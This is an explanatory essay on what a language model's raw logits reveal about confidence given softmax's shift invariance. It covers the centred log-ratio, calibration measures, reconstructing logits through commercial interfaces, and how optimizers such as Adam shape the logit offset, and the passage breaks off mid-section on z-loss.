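# What raw logits can say about a model's confidence, given that softmax ignores a constant added to all of them

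## Logits, softmax and three meanings of confidence

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore recover the logits from the probabilities, except for a constant added to all of them.

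Softmax gives the same probabilities when a constant is added to every logit. Researchers who try to measure how far a model's answers can be trusted disagree about whether discarding that constant loses useful information. Some treat raw logits as a measure of how much a model has learned about a subject, and blame softmax for discarding it. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still makes this claim, attributing the poor performance of probability-based methods to softmax because "softmax normalization eliminates absolute evidence scale". The algebra shows that softmax discards the constant, but not whether the constant measures evidence. The word "confidence" also refers to at least three different quantities in this literature.

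### From hidden state to probabilities

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, every layer outputs a vector of activations called the hidden state. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist.

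*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the last steps in computing logits, which are much the same in virtually all widely used models. A normalisation layer brings the vector to a standard length, commonly by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and, in some models, adds a learned bias. The result is the final hidden state. The model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final hidden state.

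Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of "cat", "dog" and "fish", and its final hidden state is (2, 1). The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1.5, 0.95) for "cat", (1.0, 0.69) for "dog" and (0.5, 1.0) for "fish". The logit of "cat" is then 1.5 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 3.95. The same calculation gives 2.69 for "dog" and 2.00 for "fish". Logits have no unit and no fixed range, and negative ones are common.

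Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Writing z for a logit and p for a probability, the rule for token i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)).

In the toy model, the three exponentials are about 51.9, 14.7 and 7.4, and their sum is about 74.1. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The software that runs the model then draws the next token at random with these probabilities, or takes the most probable one.

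### The offset

*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how softmax discards a constant added to every logit. If a model gives two tokens the logits (20, 18), their probabilities are about (0.88, 0.12). The logits (30, 28) give the same probabilities. In both pairs the first logit is 2 higher than the second, so its exponential is e², or about 7.39, times as large, and its probability is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. Adding 10 to both logits multiplies each exponential and their sum by e¹⁰, which cancels in the division.

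Adding a constant to the logits differs from multiplying them by a constant, though the phrase "absolute scale" invites confusion between the two. Doubling the logits (20, 18) to (40, 36) widens the gap from 2 to 4 and raises the first probability to 0.98. Softmax preserves the differences between logits and discards only their common level.

The usual measure of that level is the mean of all the logits, here called the offset. It is 19 for the first of the two pairs, 29 for the second, and 2.88 for the toy model. Subtracting the offset from every logit gives the centred logits, which are (1, −1) for both pairs and (1.07, −0.19, −0.88) for the toy model. Using the mean is a convention. The largest logit or the logit of some fixed token could serve instead, because either would also rise by ten when every logit rises by ten. In a real vocabulary such as GPT-2's, nearly all of the 50,257 tokens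 are absurd continuations of any given sentence, so the mean depends mostly on the logits of tokens that have almost no chance of appearing.

Customers of a commercial model generally cannot see the offset. Finlayson and colleagues note that when commercial interfaces return any numbers with the text, these are usually log-probabilities rather than logits. For the toy model, the log-probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Subtracting their mean, −1.42, gives the centred logits again, (1.07, −0.19, −0.88). A customer with the complete list of log-probabilities can therefore reconstruct the logits except for the offset. Someone who holds the model's weights can also read the offset, because they can inspect the logits before softmax is applied.

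### Aitchison's centred log-ratio

Statisticians studying compositions, which are data that carry only proportions, had a name for this centred vector long before language models existed. One example of a composition is the share of each mineral in a rock. Another is the shares of COVID-19 patients at home, in hospital and in intensive care, which Buitrago, Sosa and Melo (2025) analyse for Colombia in *Reyes's I*. Because the shares must add up to one, an increase in any share forces a decrease in at least one other, and ordinary correlations between shares are misleading.

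The Scottish statistician John Aitchison proposed working with logarithms of ratios between the parts. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues, 2022) traces the approach to a paper he read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1982. The main transformation in that paper divided every part by a single reference part. *40 years after Aitchison's article "The statistical analysis of compositional data"* (Coenders, Egozcue and colleagues, 2023) recounts that several discussants complained of the asymmetry. In his reply, Aitchison mentioned a symmetric alternative, which a 1983 paper then developed. This transformation, the centred log-ratio (clr), divides every part by the geometric mean of all the parts and then takes logarithms.

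For probabilities the recipe amounts to taking the logarithm of each and subtracting the mean of the logarithms:

clr(p)_i = log p_i − (log p_1 + … + log p_n) / n.

For the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the natural logarithms are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303, and their mean is −1.423. Subtracting the mean from each logarithm gives the centered log-ratio (clr), about (1.07, −0.19, −0.88). The entries of a clr always sum to zero. An entry is positive when its token's probability is above the geometric mean of the list, which is 0.241 here.

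These values are the toy model's centred logits again, and the match holds for any logits. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (Yamada, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition that the logits minus their mean equal the clr of the softmax probabilities. Aitchison might have hesitated to apply the clr here, since the 1982 paper set certain probability data apart from compositions proper. Coenders and colleagues report that the field now counts discrete probability distributions as ordinary compositions.

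An older warning, from Aitchison's *Compositional Data Analysis*, also applies to logits. Aitchison describes a planter whose contents are 3/6 water, 2/6 soil and 1/6 seed in the evening, and 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9 by morning. Rain may have raised the water from 18 kilos to 36 while the soil stayed at 12 kilos and the seed at 6. Or wind may have blown away half the soil and half the seed and left the water unchanged. Both explanations give the same proportions, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the composition, such as an empty rain gauge.

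Softmax turns a language model's logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies all the exponentiated logits by the same factor, so the total changes but the probabilities don't. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the total, but the algebra doesn't settle whether it means anything. Greenacre and colleagues discuss one example where a total should be ignored and another where it may matter. In a soil survey of Northern Ireland, the total count of charged atoms in a sample depends on how much material the laboratory processed, so analysts rightly ignore it. In body measurements of fish, overall size may deserve study because it is related to shape, since adults of a species can have different proportions from the young.

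### Two ways of reading a hidden state

Much of the evidence on this question comes from inside the model, and researchers gather it with two tools. The first is the logit lens, which *interpreting GPT* introduced. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a set of logits for every layer, and in GPT-2 the corresponding probabilities tend to approach the final prediction well before the last layer.

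The second instrument is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property they have labelled. They might record the hidden states for a thousand quiz questions, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the hidden state. Training a probe fits new weights to the labels, whereas the logit lens reuses the model's own weights for scoring tokens.

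### Three senses of confidence

Ma and colleagues asked Meta's LLaMA-2 to name one president. The most probable first token, the start of "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377. The probability was low because the model divided it among many correct answers, such as Barack Obama and Abraham Lincoln, though it would usually be read as a sign that the model was unsure. In contrast, when asked about the future of the universe, the model had only one hypothesis and gave it a very high probability, according to the paper, although the physics remains unsettled.

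For a sharper contrast, suppose a model has learned a wrong answer to a factual question from its training text and gives that answer a probability of 0.99 every time it is asked. Is this model more confident than the one that names a president?

The first sense of confidence is output probability, the number that softmax assigns to an output. In this sense, the model is more confident in the repeated error, at 0.99, than in the correct president, at 0.377. A user who sorted answers by output probability would therefore rank the error higher.

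The second sense is evidence strength, meaning how much relevant training experience supposedly supports a prediction. Ma and colleagues illustrate it by comparing a model that has seen a question three times during training, with answers a, b and c, to one that has seen it 3,000 times with the same three answers. If the answers are equally common in both cases, each model could give each answer a probability of one third, despite a thousandfold difference in experience. They propose that the raw logits reflect this difference. However, nobody observes evidence strength directly, and Ma and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for the kind of uncertainty it is meant to reveal. For US presidents, the evidence is presumably ample. For the repeated error, it could be ample or thin, because a popular misconception may occur thousands of times in the training text and an obscure mistake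 only once or twice.

The third meaning is the chance of being correct, which is how often answers given in such a state are right. It is close to one for the president and zero for the repeated error, the reverse of their order by output probability. This chance describes a class of cases rather than a single answer, so measuring it takes many questions with known answers. It can match output probability, and statisticians call a model well calibrated at 0.8 if it is right on 80% of the questions where its answer has that probability. But the two need not agree, and there is no reason to expect them to when several answers are right. Adding up the probabilities of all the presidents' names would bring them closer together, but this requires already knowing which names to include.

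Adding a constant to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so (20, 18) and (30, 28) are equally confident in that sense. The algebra doesn't settle whether a high offset goes with either of the other two kinds of confidence. Training might raise the offset as relevant examples accumulate, or the offset might drift for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Answers given at an offset of 29 might be right more often than answers given with the same probabilities at an offset of 19, or they might not.

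## What the probabilities determine and what they leave open

Softmax discards only the offset, as a few lines of algebra can prove. Any measure computed from a model's logits therefore either depends on the offset or can be computed from the probabilities alone.

### Three results about softmax

Write LSE(z) for the log-sum-exp of a logit vector z, which is the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits. Softmax divides each exponentiated logit by that sum, so taking logarithms gives

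log p_i = z_i − LSE(z).

A log-probability is therefore a logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits, which is the same for every token. The toy model of the previous section has logits of 3.95 for "cat", 2.69 for "dog" and 2.00 for "fish". Their log-sum-exp is 4.30, so the log-probability of "dog" is 2.69 − 4.30 = −1.61.

Now suppose that two logit vectors, z and z′, give the same probabilities. Then z_i − LSE(z) equals z′_i − LSE(z′) for every token, and rearranging gives

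z′_i − z_i = LSE(z′) − LSE(z).

The right-hand side is the same for every token, so the two vectors differ by a constant. Adding a constant also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two logit vectors give the same probabilities exactly when they differ by a constant. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) rely on this in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* when they describe a reasoning model as a softmax over whole solutions instead of single tokens. Once a convention fixes the constant, each distribution over solutions has exactly one set of logits.

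The clr supplies such a convention, because its entries always sum to zero. It maps lists of positive probabilities one-to-one onto the vectors that sum to zero, and softmax reverses it. The clr of a list p is log p minus a constant, which softmax ignores, so softmax returns p. In the other direction, softmax turns a vector v that sums to zero into probabilities whose logarithms are v minus LSE(v). The mean of those logarithms is −LSE(v), because v has mean zero, so subtracting it leaves v.

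*The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) uses this map to study decisions under uncertainty, where it turns Bayes' rule into addition. In one of Yanç's examples, two hypotheses are equally probable, and a signal has probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The clr of the starting beliefs is (0, 0), and the clr of the likelihoods is (0.69, −0.69). Softmax turns their sum, (0.69, −0.69), into the correct updated beliefs, 0.8 and 0.2. Likelihoods of 0.08 and 0.02 would have the same clr and lead to the same beliefs. Centred coordinates therefore keep everything in the evidence that favours one hypothesis over another.

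The third result is that a score computed from logits is shift-invariant exactly when it can be computed from the probabilities alone. The log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant, so a shift-invariant function gives the same value for both. Conversely, adding a constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any function of the probabilities is shift-invariant. Ma, Zhou and Yu (2026) prove this as a theorem in *Observation-Aligned Mask Priors for Learning Physical Fields from Authentic Occlusions*, and add that only one function of the probabilities matches each shift-invariant function of the logits.

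A shift-invariant score, however elaborate, contains no information that the probabilities lack. Researchers sometimes credit a score's success to information that softmax discards. They can check whether the score uses any such information by adding ten to every logit and recomputing it. If the score stays the same, that explanation must be wrong.

Ma, Zhou and Yu needed the theorem for a problem in which the lost constant matters for one task but not for another. To reconstruct ocean measurements from satellite images with gaps, they train a network on maps of which pixels are missing. They represent each pixel by a pair of numbers, (5.4, 0) for one kind and (0, 5.4) for the other, and add random noise to both numbers. If the noisy pair is (6.4, 1.0), softmax gives the first kind a probability of 0.9955, the same as for (5.4, 0), so the best guess about the pixel is also the same. The best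 guess about the noise differs, because noise must have raised both numbers in (6.4, 1.0) by about one. A network that receives only the softmax of the pair can therefore identify the pixel but cannot estimate the noise.

The constant is informative about the noise in that case because the noise went into the raw numbers. Likewise, whether a language model's offset is informative about anything depends on what produces it.

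All three results assume that no probability is exactly zero. Finite logits always give positive probabilities in theory, but a computer can round very small ones to zero. In the common single-precision format, this happens to probabilities below about 10⁻⁴⁵, which correspond to logits more than about 104 below the log-sum-exp. If two tokens' probabilities both round to zero, they no longer show which token had the higher logit. Software often stores log-probabilities instead, which avoids the problem.

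### How relative scores fix absolute probabilities

Softmax depends only on differences between logits, but the logits for the whole vocabulary still determine each token's probability, not just its rank, because the probabilities must add up to one. In the toy model, "cat" is seven times as probable as "fish", and "dog" is twice as probable as "fish". The three probabilities together are therefore ten times that of "fish". Since they add up to one, "fish" has a probability of 0.1, "dog" 0.2 and "cat" 0.7.

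*A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) uses the same method for any number of outputs. Setting the last logit to zero makes every other logit the logarithm of the ratio of that output's probability to the last one's. With K outputs there are K − 1 such ratios, and they determine all K probabilities. For GPT-2, 50,256 ratios determine the probabilities of 50,257 tokens. A logit vector contains one additional number, the offset.

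Calculating probabilities from their ratios requires the ratios for the whole vocabulary. If we knew only that "cat" is 3.5 times as probable as "dog", their probabilities could be 0.7 and 0.2, or 0.07 and 0.02 with "fish" at 0.91. If we know every ratio, we can calculate every probability, so not knowing the constant doesn't limit what we can say about confidence in the sense of output probability.

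### Which readings depend on the offset

The table below applies two changes to the toy model's logits. The first adds ten to each logit, and the second doubles each one.

| Reading | Original logits | Ten added to each | Each doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Entropy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Logit of "cat" minus logit of "dog" | 1.26 | 1.26 | 2.52 |
| Length of the centred vector | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
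| Logit of "dog" | 2.69 | 12.69 | 5.38 |
| Largest logit | 3.95 | 13.95 | 7.90 |
| Log-sum-exp | 4.30 | 14.30 | 8.00 |
| Offset | 2.88 | 12.88 | 5.76 |

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the first four readings unchanged. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is the probability-weighted average of −log p over the tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. Logit differences are a standard tool for tracing a model's choice between two tokens to its internal parts. The length of the centred vector is the square root of the sum of the squared centred logits. In Aitchison's geometry for compositions, this length is the distance between the model's distribution and the uniform one, in which all outputs are equally probable. Yamada and colleagues extend this geometry to data with a tree structure.

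Adding ten to every logit raises the other four readings by ten. One of them is the log-sum-exp, whose negative is the energy score that researchers use to flag unfamiliar images.

A confidence measure that depends on the offset may not add any information beyond the probabilities. In a trained model, the offset could vary with the probabilities, since both come from the same hidden state. The largest logit might then predict correct answers only because it tracks the probability of the top token. To show that the offset itself helps, a researcher has to compare the raw-logit measure with measures that use only the probabilities.

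As the last column shows, doubling the logits does change the probabilities, and we can work out the new ones from the old ones alone. Squaring the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.54, gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (Beggas, 2026) gives the general rule that multiplying all logits by t raises each probability to the power t before renormalising. A language model's temperature setting works this way, because the software divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax.

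Beggas also proves that stretching a nonzero centred vector without changing its direction always lowers the entropy. Stretching raises the probability of whichever output already leads. If that output is wrong, the model becomes more confident in the error, so a long centred vector doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The length doesn't determine the top probability either. With three tokens, a centred vector of length 1.40 gives the top token a probability of 0.74 if the other two are tied. If the top two are tied, each has a probability of only 0.46.

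### The log-sum-exp of centred logits

The log-sum-exp rises with the offset, but part of it does not depend on the offset at all. Averaging log p_i = z_i − LSE(z) over all tokens and rearranging gives

LSE(z) − mean(z) = −mean(log p).

The left-hand side is the log-sum-exp of the centred logits, since subtracting a constant from every logit lowers the log-sum-exp by the same amount. The right-hand side contains only probabilities. We can rewrite it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each of K outputs a probability of 1/K. The divergence of the model's distribution p from u is

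KL(u||p) = (1/K) × the sum over all outputs of log((1/K) / p_i) = −log K − mean(log p).

Putting the two together,

LSE(centred logits) = log K + KL(u||p).

Beggas gives a more general formula for the divergence between a target distribution and a model's prediction, and it reduces to this one when the target is uniform. For the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), log K is log 3, or 1.10, and the divergence is 0.32. Their sum is 1.42, the negative of the mean log-probability of −1.42 from the previous section.

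Adding back the offset splits the raw log-sum-exp into

LSE(z) = offset + log K + KL(u||p).

For the toy model this is 2.88 + 1.10 + 0.32 = 4.30. Adding ten to every logit changes only the first term. The second term is the same for every prompt because the vocabulary size is fixed. A score based on the log-sum-exp therefore combines the offset with a divergence, and only the divergence can be computed from the probabilities. If the score predicts which answers are right, either the offset or the divergence could be responsible.

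There is some evidence that the divergence is useful without the offset. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed averaging KL(u||p) over all the tokens of a response, and called the result self-certainty. They mention an equivalent version that leaves out log K, which is exactly the centred log-sum-exp averaged over tokens. They wanted to choose a good response from many that a model had written to the same question, without using a second model.

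In one experiment, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of a set of fairly hard mathematics problems. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. A common alternative measure, based only on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, did not clearly separate the two groups and gave higher scores to responses that contained no answer.

On mathematics problems with clear final answers, however, choosing the most self-certain response was less accurate than taking the most common answer among the same number of responses. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods by giving responses with higher self-certainty more votes, which did better than an ordinary majority vote. Self-certainty thus carries some information about the chance that a response is correct, even though the offset does not affect it.

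Other researchers have since adopted the measure. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) uses it to choose the next step in a chain of reasoning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines it as a reward for training models to write code, alongside a reward based on entropy.

Self-certainty and entropy both measure how far a distribution is from uniform, but they weight the tokens differently. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so tokens that almost never appear barely affect it. Self-certainty, KL(u||p), gives every token the same weight, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it mostly reflects how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

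### Why centring does not make contexts comparable

Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant, but a token's centred logit still doesn't mean the same thing in every context. Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in one context and (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) in another. The first token's centred logit nearly doubles, from about 1.07 to 2.07, even though its probability falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the second token becomes almost as likely.

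The reason is that the clr compares a token with the geometric mean of all the probabilities, which itself changes with the context. In the first context the geometric mean is 0.241, and in the second it is 0.063, because the third token has become so rare. Combining the equations above gives

clr(p)_i = log p_i + log K + KL(u||p).

From the first context to the second, log p for the first token falls by 0.34, but the divergence rises by 1.34, from 0.32 to 1.67, so the clr rises by 1.00 (the figures are rounded). The increase is not evidence for the first token over the second, because both have a clr of 2.07 in the second context.

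Large vocabularies make the effect stronger. Suppose that one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the remaining 0.01 equally. If the logits of the others all fall by five, the top token's clr rises by almost exactly five, but its probability rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999, which would make little difference to the text the model writes.

The same two contexts of three tokens show that shift-invariant measures can disagree about confidence. The model is more confident in the first context if we measure by top probability (0.7 against 0.5). It is slightly more confident in the second if we measure by entropy (0.70 against 0.80, where lower means more confident), and much more confident in the second if we use KL(u||p). All three measures can be computed from the probabilities, so the missing constant doesn't cause the disagreement.

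The log-probability is the safer choice for comparing one token across contexts, because equal log-probabilities always mean equal probabilities. The difference between two tokens' centred logits is also comparable across contexts, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 1.26 means that one token is 3.5 times as probable as the other in any context.

### A second loss of level in multiple-choice tests

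Many tests of language models use multiple-choice questions and record the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. These four probabilities rarely add up to one, because the model gives some probability to other tokens. Researchers often divide each probability by the sum of the four, which gives the same result as applying softmax to the four logits alone.

Renormalising over the four letters also discards their total probability, or label mass. If a model gives the letters probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the label mass is 1.0 and renormalising changes nothing. If it gives them 0.07, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.005, the label mass is only 0.1, with the other 90% of the probability on other tokens, but renormalising produces the same four numbers as in the first case. Unlike the offset, the label mass can be calculated from the original probabilities, so researchers can choose whether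 to keep it.

One reason to keep the label mass is that a low value might be a sign of doubt about all four options. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, expected raw label probabilities to express this kind of general uncertainty. They tested up to 20 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from factual recall to graduate-level science, using four versions of the prompt. The label mass depended mostly on whether a model followed the task's format.

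The first prompt was an instruction to respond only with the letter of the correct answer. The second had no instructions. It contained three worked examples in plain language and ended with "The correct answer is". For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the average label mass rose from 0.24 with the first prompt to 0.59 with the second. It fell from 0.99 to 0.36 for instruction-tuned models, and from 0.70 to 0.09 for models trained to reason at length before answering.

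The questions were the same under both prompts, so their difficulty cannot explain these swings. A model that is about to write a few words before the answer letter will give the letter a low probability, however sure it is of the answer.

Müller and colleagues conclude that raw label probabilities give a misleading picture of calibration, and that renormalised ones are more meaningful. In their example, a Mistral base model, calibration improved markedly on all the question sets after renormalising. Their wording slightly overstates the case, because they use label mass itself to measure how well a model understands the task. The reversal between the two prompts is better evidence, since it does not depend on what we call the label mass.

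Renormalising did not make the scores reliable in general. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all of the probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct, so their confidence was almost the same for every question. The Mistral models were an exception.

In this case, discarding the label mass improved the measure of confidence. The offset is a different quantity, so this result does not show that it can also be discarded without loss. Each discarded quantity therefore needs its own test before anyone treats it as a measure of confidence.

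### What a customer can reconstruct

Recovering the centred logits requires the log-probabilities of all tokens, but commercial interfaces usually return only those of the few most probable. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) worked out how to obtain the rest using a common option that lets customers add a number, called a bias, to the logits of chosen tokens.

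Suppose that the toy model's interface returns only the two most probable tokens, and the customer wants the probability of "fish", which comes third. The customer first sends an ordinary query and learns that "cat" has a log-probability of about −0.36. The customer then adds a bias of 10 to "fish", which raises its logit from 2 to 12. The interface now returns "fish" and "cat", and the log-probability of "fish" is 8.05 higher than that of "cat". Subtracting the bias of 10 gives −1.95, the difference between the original logits of "fish" and "cat". Adding −0.36 gives −2.31, so the original probability of "fish" was about 0.10.

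The method works because subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the log-sum-exp, which the bias changes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an interface that returns five at a time, a complete list takes 25,000 queries.

Fewer queries are needed once enough complete lists have been collected, because a model computes all its logits from a hidden state that has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. With complete lists from as many prompts as the hidden state has entries, any later list can be reconstructed from a small part of it. For a hidden state of 4,096 entries, each new list then takes only about 800 queries. The same approach produced an estimate that the hidden state of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo was about that size.

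No series of such queries can reveal the offset. If the provider added ten to all the logits before applying the customer's biases, every biased logit would also be ten higher, and every reply would be identical.

Customers also face practical limits. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper on model signatures, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of its models. Providers may also apply a temperature before they return the log-probabilities. Customers then recover the centred logits divided by that temperature, and need to know its value to undo the division.

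A customer who sees only the five most probable tokens knows their probabilities and the differences between their logits. The clr, the length of the centred vector and self-certainty don't depend on the offset, but the customer can't compute them without the probabilities of the missing tokens.

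## How training sets the offset, and how it can be changed without changing any output

A language model's probabilities don't determine its offset, and the loss that trains the model doesn't depend on the offset either. Its value comes instead from the random starting weights, the rule for updating them, and any penalties that the developers add.

### A gradient that sums to zero

A language model learns by predicting each next token of its training text. If the token that actually comes next is t, the cross-entropy loss for that prediction is −log p_t. Since log p_t = z_t − LSE(z), the loss is

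loss = LSE(z) − z_t.

Training needs the gradient of this loss, which is the list of its derivatives with respect to each logit. The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to z_i is p_i, and the derivative of z_t is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Writing y_i for that 1 or 0,

∂loss/∂z_i = p_i − y_i.

Suppose the toy model gives "cat", "dog" and "fish" the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the next token turns out to be "dog". The gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of "dog" and lowers the other two. The gradient's entries always sum to zero, because the probabilities add up to one and so do the y_i.

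A training example therefore never pushes all the logits up or down together, although some defences of raw-logit scores rely on the assumption that cross-entropy penalises such shifts. One practical result is that developers who monitor only the cross-entropy cannot see the offset drifting, as Kim (2026) points out in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*.

### The mean unembedding vector

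Training changes the logits only through the model's weights. Token i's logit is the dot product of its row w_i in the unembedding matrix with the final hidden state h, so the gradient for that row is (p_i − y_i)h. These gradients sum to zero across all rows. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) uses this to prove that gradients from the output side of the model never move the mean unembedding vector under plain gradient descent. The result also holds with momentum, a common variant that averages recent gradients.

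In the toy model, the rows are (1.5, 0.95), (1.0, 0.69) and (0.5, 1.0), so their mean is (1.0, 0.88). Its dot product with the hidden state (2, 1) is 2.88, the offset. If "dog" is correct and the learning rate is 0.1, one step of gradient descent changes the rows as follows:

- "cat" moves by (−0.14, −0.07), to (1.36, 0.88).
- "dog" moves by (0.16, 0.08), to (1.16, 0.77).
- "fish" moves by (−0.02, −0.01), to (0.48, 0.99).

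The mean is still (1.0, 0.88).

The layers below the unembedding matrix learn from the gradient with respect to h, which is the sum of (p_i − y_i)w_i over all tokens. Adding the same vector to every row of the matrix doesn't change this gradient, because the p_i − y_i sum to zero. The toy model's gradient is (0.30, 0.21) whether or not we first subtract (1.0, 0.88) from each row. The gradient from cross-entropy therefore doesn't depend on the mean unembedding vector, so it doesn't specifically train these layers to produce hidden states that point along that vector or away from it.

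Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive the same conserved quantity from a general principle analogous to conservation laws in physics. If a change to the weights never alters the loss, some combination of the weights stays constant when training takes very small steps. For softmax, the sum of each column of the last weight matrix stays constant, and together these sums equal the mean row multiplied by the number of outputs. Each column of the gradient sums to zero for every batch, so random variation between batches cannot change the sums either.

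The offset can still change, because it is the dot product of the mean unembedding vector and the hidden state, which differs from one prompt to the next and changes during training. With the mean vector (1.0, 0.88), the hidden state (2, 1) has an offset of 2.88, but (−2, 1) has an offset of −1.12. The offset could therefore be related to what a model knows if its hidden states for familiar and unfamiliar subjects happen to differ along the mean vector, though cross-entropy does nothing to create such a relationship.

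### Initialisation and weight decay

If nothing moves the mean unembedding vector, it keeps its random starting value, which is usually tiny. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens and hidden states with 768 entries of typical size 1, and its unembedding weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Each logit then has a standard deviation of about 0.55. The offset is the mean of all 50,000 logits, so its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of the square root of 50,000, or about 224, which makes it about 0.0025.

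Weight decay, which reduces every weight slightly at each step, shrinks the mean vector further. Kunin and colleagues show that, under gradient descent with weight decay, the column sums fall exponentially towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.005, each step multiplies them by 0.9995, so they halve about every 1,400 steps. In tests on VGG-16, an image classifier, the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly.

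Their formula for the mean vector uses the starting weights, the rate of decay and the elapsed training time, but not the data or the task. We could therefore calculate the final mean vector before training the network on any images. In this setting, the mean vector cannot be a record of accumulated evidence.

### Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, so weights that usually have small gradients take larger steps for a gradient of a given size. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that this rescaling is enough to move the mean unembedding vector, because the gradients sum to zero across tokens before rescaling but generally not after.

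On the first step of training, each gradient is divided by its own size, which leaves only its sign. With a learning rate of 0.1, every weight in the toy model's "cat" and "fish" rows falls by 0.1, and every weight in the "dog" row rises by 0.1. The mean row moves from (1.0, 0.88) to about (0.97, 0.85), and the offset for the same hidden state falls from 2.88 to 2.78. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every row except the correct token's would move together.

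Later steps are less extreme, but they still favour rare tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average squared gradient of a token's row was roughly proportional to the token's frequency in the training text. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore multiplies its gradients by a factor about 100 times larger.

To test the explanation, they designed Coupled Adam, which divides by the same average for every token, so the updates sum to zero again. They trained GPT-2-style models of 125 million parameters on up to 20 billion tokens, changing only the optimizer for the embedding weights. The table gives the length of the mean vector after training.

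| Training tokens | Adam | Coupled Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 billion | 1.58 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 billion | 2.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Adam's update rule makes the mean vector grow during training, so the growth is not a sign that the model has accumulated evidence. Under Adam, the vector nearly doubled in length between 5 and 20 billion tokens. Models trained on the same amount of text with Coupled Adam had mean vectors about a twentieth as long, and they predicted slightly better, with a test loss of 2.97 at 20 billion tokens against 3.03 for Adam.

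### Tied embeddings

Many models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute logits, which is called weight tying. If the same vector is added to every row of a tied matrix, the resulting shift in the logits still cancels in softmax, but the input to the first layer also changes, so the model's predictions generally change. The gradient that reaches the matrix through the input embeddings need not sum to zero across tokens.

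All the models in the table had tied embeddings, yet the mean vector stayed very close to zero under gradient descent, so the input side had little effect there. The input side may matter more in larger models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, and its mean vector reached a length of 0.49 even with Coupled Adam, compared with 0.96 with Adam. They suspect that weight tying is the cause but did not test this.

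### Penalties on the log-sum-exp

Some developers add a term to the loss that does depend on the offset. The most common is z-loss, a small multiple of the squared log-sum-exp. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the technical report on an openly documented model, gives a typical version:

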